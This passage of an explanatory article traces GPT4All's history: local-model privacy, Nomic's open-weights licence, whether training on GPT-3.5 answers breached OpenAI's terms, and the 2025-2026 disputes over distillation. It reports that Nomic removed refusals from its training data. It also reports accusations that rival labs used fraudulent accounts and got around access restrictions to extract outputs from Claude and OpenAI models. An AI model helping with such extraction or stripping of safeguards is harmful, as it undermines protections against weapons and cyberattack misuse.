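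Users can check that a model runs locally without reading any code. As Mulyar pointed out, they can download a model, turn off the internet and keep asking questions, even in the middle of a jungle. If the model still answers, it can't be relying on a distant server. The program could still save the conversation and send it later, but published source code helps people check for that.

Running a model offline keeps a lawyer's question private, but it also prevents the provider from seeing a fraudster's request. Nomic could have built in a filter to block some requests on the user's machine, but anyone could have deleted it from the open code or run the same weights in another program. A filter that reported suspicious questions to Nomic would have ended the privacy that users wanted. Better engineering at Nomic would therefore not have avoided the choice between privacy and oversight.

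How much weight each side deserves depends on what people do with the model. Most of the conversations that escape oversight would not have interested any investigator. For a weak chatbot, privacy for tens of thousands of ordinary users seems well worth losing a little information about a few bad ones. The missing logs matter much more for a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network, even if the proportion of bad users is the same.

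The privacy argument is also narrower than the case for open weights. It supports running a model locally, but many people use open models through hosted services, where the operator can read everything they type. Privacy in GPT4All also depends on the user's choices, since the program later connected to hosted models and let people share usage data with Nomic.

### A licence that demanded open weights

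In August 2023 Nomic AI tried to make other developers open their models too, by attaching a condition to its new code. The code let GPT4All run on ordinary graphics cards through Vulkan, a standard that works across manufacturers. Most AI software then needed expensive Nvidia cards. Nomic wrote in its announcement that access to powerful models "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few organizations".

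Nomic AI's *Software for Open Models License (SOM)* (2023) required anyone who ran a model with the licensed software to make the model and its weights publicly available, free of charge, on terms that let others use, change and redistribute them. Those terms could still forbid commercial use. Nomic designed the licence with Heather Meeker, a specialist in open-source licensing. It extended to models an idea found in many open-source licences, which require people who distribute a modified program to share their changes. Nomic gave LLaMA and Falcon as examples of models that qualified, and GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard as ones that did not.

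Under the licence, the released materials "must include" the weights and "may include" the input data or a description of it. A developer could therefore comply without disclosing what the model was trained on, which is the secrecy that Birhane objected to. Nomic had been more open with its own models than it required others to be, and it ended its announcement with the slogan "open-source the data, open-source the models, gpt4all."

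The condition also applied to people who never shared their model. Suppose a clinic fine-tuned LLaMA on its patients' records and ran the result on its own graphics card with Nomic's code. The licence would have required it to publish the weights, which could have exposed patient information because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Here Nomic's case for openness conflicted with its case for privacy. The licence also made no exception for models too dangerous to publish. In practice, the clinic could have ignored the condition with little risk, because Nomic couldn't see which model an offline program was running.

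It could also have avoided the condition legally. The licence covered only the Vulkan code, and Nomic kept the code for running models on an ordinary processor under its original open-source licence. *Nomic vulkan backend licensed under the Software for Open Models License (SOM)* (Treat, 2023) added the new code, but the package for programmers still used the ordinary processor by default.

The condition probably mattered for only about five months. Nomic offered its Vulkan code to llama.cpp, which GPT4All depended on, and the project accepted it as *Nomic Vulkan backend*. *llama.cpp* uses the MIT licence, which lets people run any model, open or closed. On 25 January 2024, Van Bortel moved GPT4All to the version prepared for llama.cpp (*backend*, 2024). The old licence file was still in GPT4All's repository that May, but by then a developer with a closed model could get Nomic's graphics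 code from llama.cpp without having to publish anything.

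## Whether training on GPT-3.5 answers broke OpenAI's terms

Nomic, which by August 2023 was writing licence conditions for other developers, had probably broken OpenAI's terms that spring by training GPT4All on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nomic had to accept those terms to use GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they forbade customers to build competing models from its answers. OpenAI would have struggled to enforce that ban against Nomic, and there is no public sign that it tried.

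### The clause, and how Nomic described it

The version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* that applied to Nomic dates from 14 March 2023, six days before Nomic began collecting answers. Customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms also banned automated extraction of data except through the API. Nomic had paid to use the API, so only the ban on competing models was a problem.

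In their first report, Anand and colleagues described the clause in OpenAI's terms as a ban on models that "compete commercially with OpenAI", though the clause didn't include the word "commercially". They also licensed the weights and data for research only, citing both LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms. That restriction might have kept Nomic within the rules if OpenAI had banned only commercial competition, but the clause had no exception for research or free models.

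On 28 August 2023 OpenAI gave API customers separate terms. These *Business terms* (2023) kept the ban but let customers use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to build models that sort or classify data if they did not distribute those models. Neither exception covers a chatbot released for public download. The ban also appears in the November 2023 version and in the later *Services Agreement*. These versions came too late to govern what Nomic did in March, but they suggest that OpenAI wrote exceptions when it wanted them.

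### GPT4All-J and Dolly 2.0

In April 2023 Nomic released GPT4All-J under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work. Nomic had previously prohibited commercial use for two reasons, Meta's non-commercial licence for LLaMA and OpenAI's terms. Replacing LLaMA with GPT-J removed the first restriction, but the training answers still came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Nomic could not waive OpenAI's terms. In their later history of the project, Anand and colleagues discuss only LLaMA's licence as an obstacle.

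GPT4All-J is harder to defend than the first model. Even Nomic read OpenAI's terms as banning commercial competition, and Nomic was now offering a chatbot for commercial use.

Databricks had the same problem after training its first Dolly model on Stanford's Alpaca data, which came from an OpenAI model. For Dolly 2.0, released on 12 April 2023, it asked its own employees to write the examples instead. More than 5,000 of them produced about 15,000 prompt-response pairs, which Databricks published for commercial use (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, *Free Dolly*, 2023).

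That is about 3% as many examples as in the first GPT4All's training set, but the 12-billion-weight Dolly 2.0 averaged 58.4 on Nomic's reasoning tests, against 58.2 for the first version of GPT4All-J. The comparison is rough because Dolly's base model was twice the size of GPT4All-J's and fine-tuning barely changed these scores. Still, Databricks avoided OpenAI's answers with little loss that the tests could detect. Nomic gave up the legal advantage of avoiding them when it mixed Dolly's data with answers from GPT-3.5 to train Snoozy.

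### What OpenAI could have claimed

The most thorough legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They name GPT4All among the many models and datasets that developers built despite such restrictions, and they doubt that AI companies could enforce the restrictions in a US court.

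OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on whether GPT4All competed with it, and clearly does for GPT4All-J. Both companies' products were general chatbots that answered the same kinds of request, and Anand and colleagues presented GPT4All as an open alternative to GPT-4. The clause was about developing a competing model, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed to show that Nomic sold anything. Nomic could have argued that GPT4All did not compete at all, because the first model was free, limited to research and much weaker than GPT-3.5. Courts also tend to read unclear wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it, which here was OpenAI.

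A court might still refuse to enforce the ban. Henderson and Lemley cite a 1990 case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, in which an appeals court held that a software company had misused its copyright by forbidding customers to compete with it for 99 years. That doctrine applies to copyright suits, but they expect judges to be suspicious of any company that requires its users to promise not to compete with it.

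The ban also doesn't cover everyone, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. Nomic agreed to OpenAI's terms when it used the API, but a stranger who downloaded Nomic's 437,605 pairs did not. Hartford reads the October 2024 terms the same way in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*. He builds open models, so he has an interest in this reading, and it carries no legal authority, but the two academics agree with him on this point. They add that even a customer who ran queries for somebody else's project would probably not break the terms, because AI companies generally let customers share output.

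Downloaders who had their own OpenAI accounts, as many AI developers did, had agreed to OpenAI's terms themselves. The March 2023 clause covered "output from the Services" and did not limit this to the customer's own output, so OpenAI could have argued that these downloaders had promised not to build competing models from anyone's GPT-3.5 answers, including Nomic's.

OpenAI probably has no copyright in the answers, which it could otherwise enforce even against people who never agreed to its terms. The US Copyright Office stated in March 2023 that a work needs a human author and that a machine's response to a prompt generally has none. OpenAI's terms transferred its rights in the output only to customers who complied, so Nomic may never have received them, but this matters only if OpenAI had any rights to transfer.

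Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably lack copyright too, because an automated process produces them. This would undermine Nomic's licences as well as OpenAI's terms. The research-only notice on the first GPT4All and the Apache licence on GPT4All-J's weights may have covered almost nothing that copyright protects. Nomic's later Software for Open Models License had a stronger legal basis, because it covered code that people had written.

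Without copyright, OpenAI would have to rely on the contract, and federal copyright law sometimes overrides contracts that try to recreate copyright by other means. Lawyers call this preemption, and US courts disagree about how far it goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. Many courts have followed it.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a contract claim by a website that collected song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was really claiming control over copying.
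- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims against a company that scraped and sold public posts from X, partly because X would have been creating a private copyright system.

Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to a dispute over distillation, because OpenAI would also be using a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own. They expect bans on competing models to be the easiest AI terms to defeat. Terms against harmful uses have a better chance of being upheld, since they protect the public and not just the company's sales.

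OpenAI might not have gained much even if it had won. It could close Nomic's account without going to court. The March terms also made customers cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees from a breach, with no cap on the amount. But OpenAI would have had to show how much it lost when people chose a weaker, free chatbot, and that is hard to measure. The terms sent most disputes to arbitration but let OpenAI ask a court for an injunction. That could have stopped Nomic from distributing GPT4All, but thousands of people already had copies. Meta had the same difficulty with LLaMA. It began sending takedown notices in March 2023 and eventually gave up as the model spread.

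As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sought damages or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Nobody appears to have reported that OpenAI sued Nomic, threatened to sue it or closed its account, though an account closure might never have become public. OpenAI had a good reason not to sue, because it argues in court that it may train on other people's text without permission, and a lawsuit would have raised the question of why others could not train on OpenAI's text.

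No one seems to have directly rebutted the article. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes a collection of legally safer training data, comes closest to a contrary view. It says contract claims may remain a separate legal risk even if courts decide that AI training is fair use under copyright law. That passage is mainly about the terms of ordinary websites, so the risk applies to OpenAI as much as to Nomic. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further than Henderson and Lemley and propose voiding problematic AI terms and penalising companies that keep using unenforceable ones.

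### Copied abilities and lost safeguards

OpenAI's clause protects its business. It does not specifically address the separate complaint that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer who trained a competing chatbot on GPT-3.5's answers would have broken the clause even if the chatbot kept all of GPT-3.5's refusals.

The safety complaint partly fits GPT4All, since Nomic removed refusals from the training data. But GPT4All did not copy much ability, and a May 2023 study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, suggested that this was typical. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but more careful tests showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover. The models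 had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not what it knew. Switching to a better base model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT answers to the training data.

The same study found that imitation made the models less likely to produce toxic text. Distillation can therefore also pass on some of the original model's safety behavior, depending on which examples the developer keeps.

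The finding about ability no longer holds as a general rule. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model that works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, many with the reasoning written out. One with seven billion weights, like the first GPT4All, scored 55.5% on a difficult American mathematics contest, where OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Its base model was already strong at mathematics, which helped. But when DeepSeek tested two methods on the same 32-billion-weight base model, training on R1's examples gave 72.6%, compared with 47% for large-scale reinforcement learning. Nomic's models could learn little from GPT-3.5's short answers except how to reply, whereas a model can also learn the method from a worked solution.

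### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and others accused DeepSeek of stealing intellectual property. The accusation of theft is doubtful if nobody owns the output, as Henderson and Lemley argue. Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by violating OpenAI's policies.

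More detailed accusations came in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It warned that models built this way could lack its safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies would benefit commercially from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

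Nomic collected about a million answers, more than the roughly 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek but fewer than the 3.4 million it attributed to Moonshot and the 13 million to MiniMax. The content of the answers matters more than their number. Nomic mostly gathered answers to everyday and programming questions, while Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of targeting Claude's strongest skills, including reasoning and coding.

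Nomic also published its staff's names, the dates, the bill and every answer it had bought, so OpenAI could have identified the breach by reading the report. In the cases Anthropic described, by contrast, false accounts and networks of resellers disguised who was asking.

The stakes have also risen, because Moonshot's best model is much closer to the best closed models than GPT4All ever was. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributes part of Chinese models' rapid progress to distillation, according to the policy journal Just Security. Chinese laboratories also do a great deal of original research, and outsiders cannot tell how much of Moonshot's progress came from distillation.

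The US government began to respond to model extraction in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of extraction and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House issued a memo promising to share information with AI companies and help them detect extraction. The Next Web noted that the memo was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS wants the government to consider sanctions against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

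The *BLADE Act* (2026), a Senate bill, would cover any foreign person who carries out a "model extraction attack" on a closed American model. Nomic is a New York company, so the bill would not cover the same conduct by Nomic. The bill treats distillation as a problem of foreign rivalry, whereas OpenAI's clause applies to every customer.

AI companies have turned to technical defences, which Henderson and Lemley had recommended over contract terms. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. A month later The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, and new limits on overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The blocks have not ended training on American models' output.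 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing it, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).
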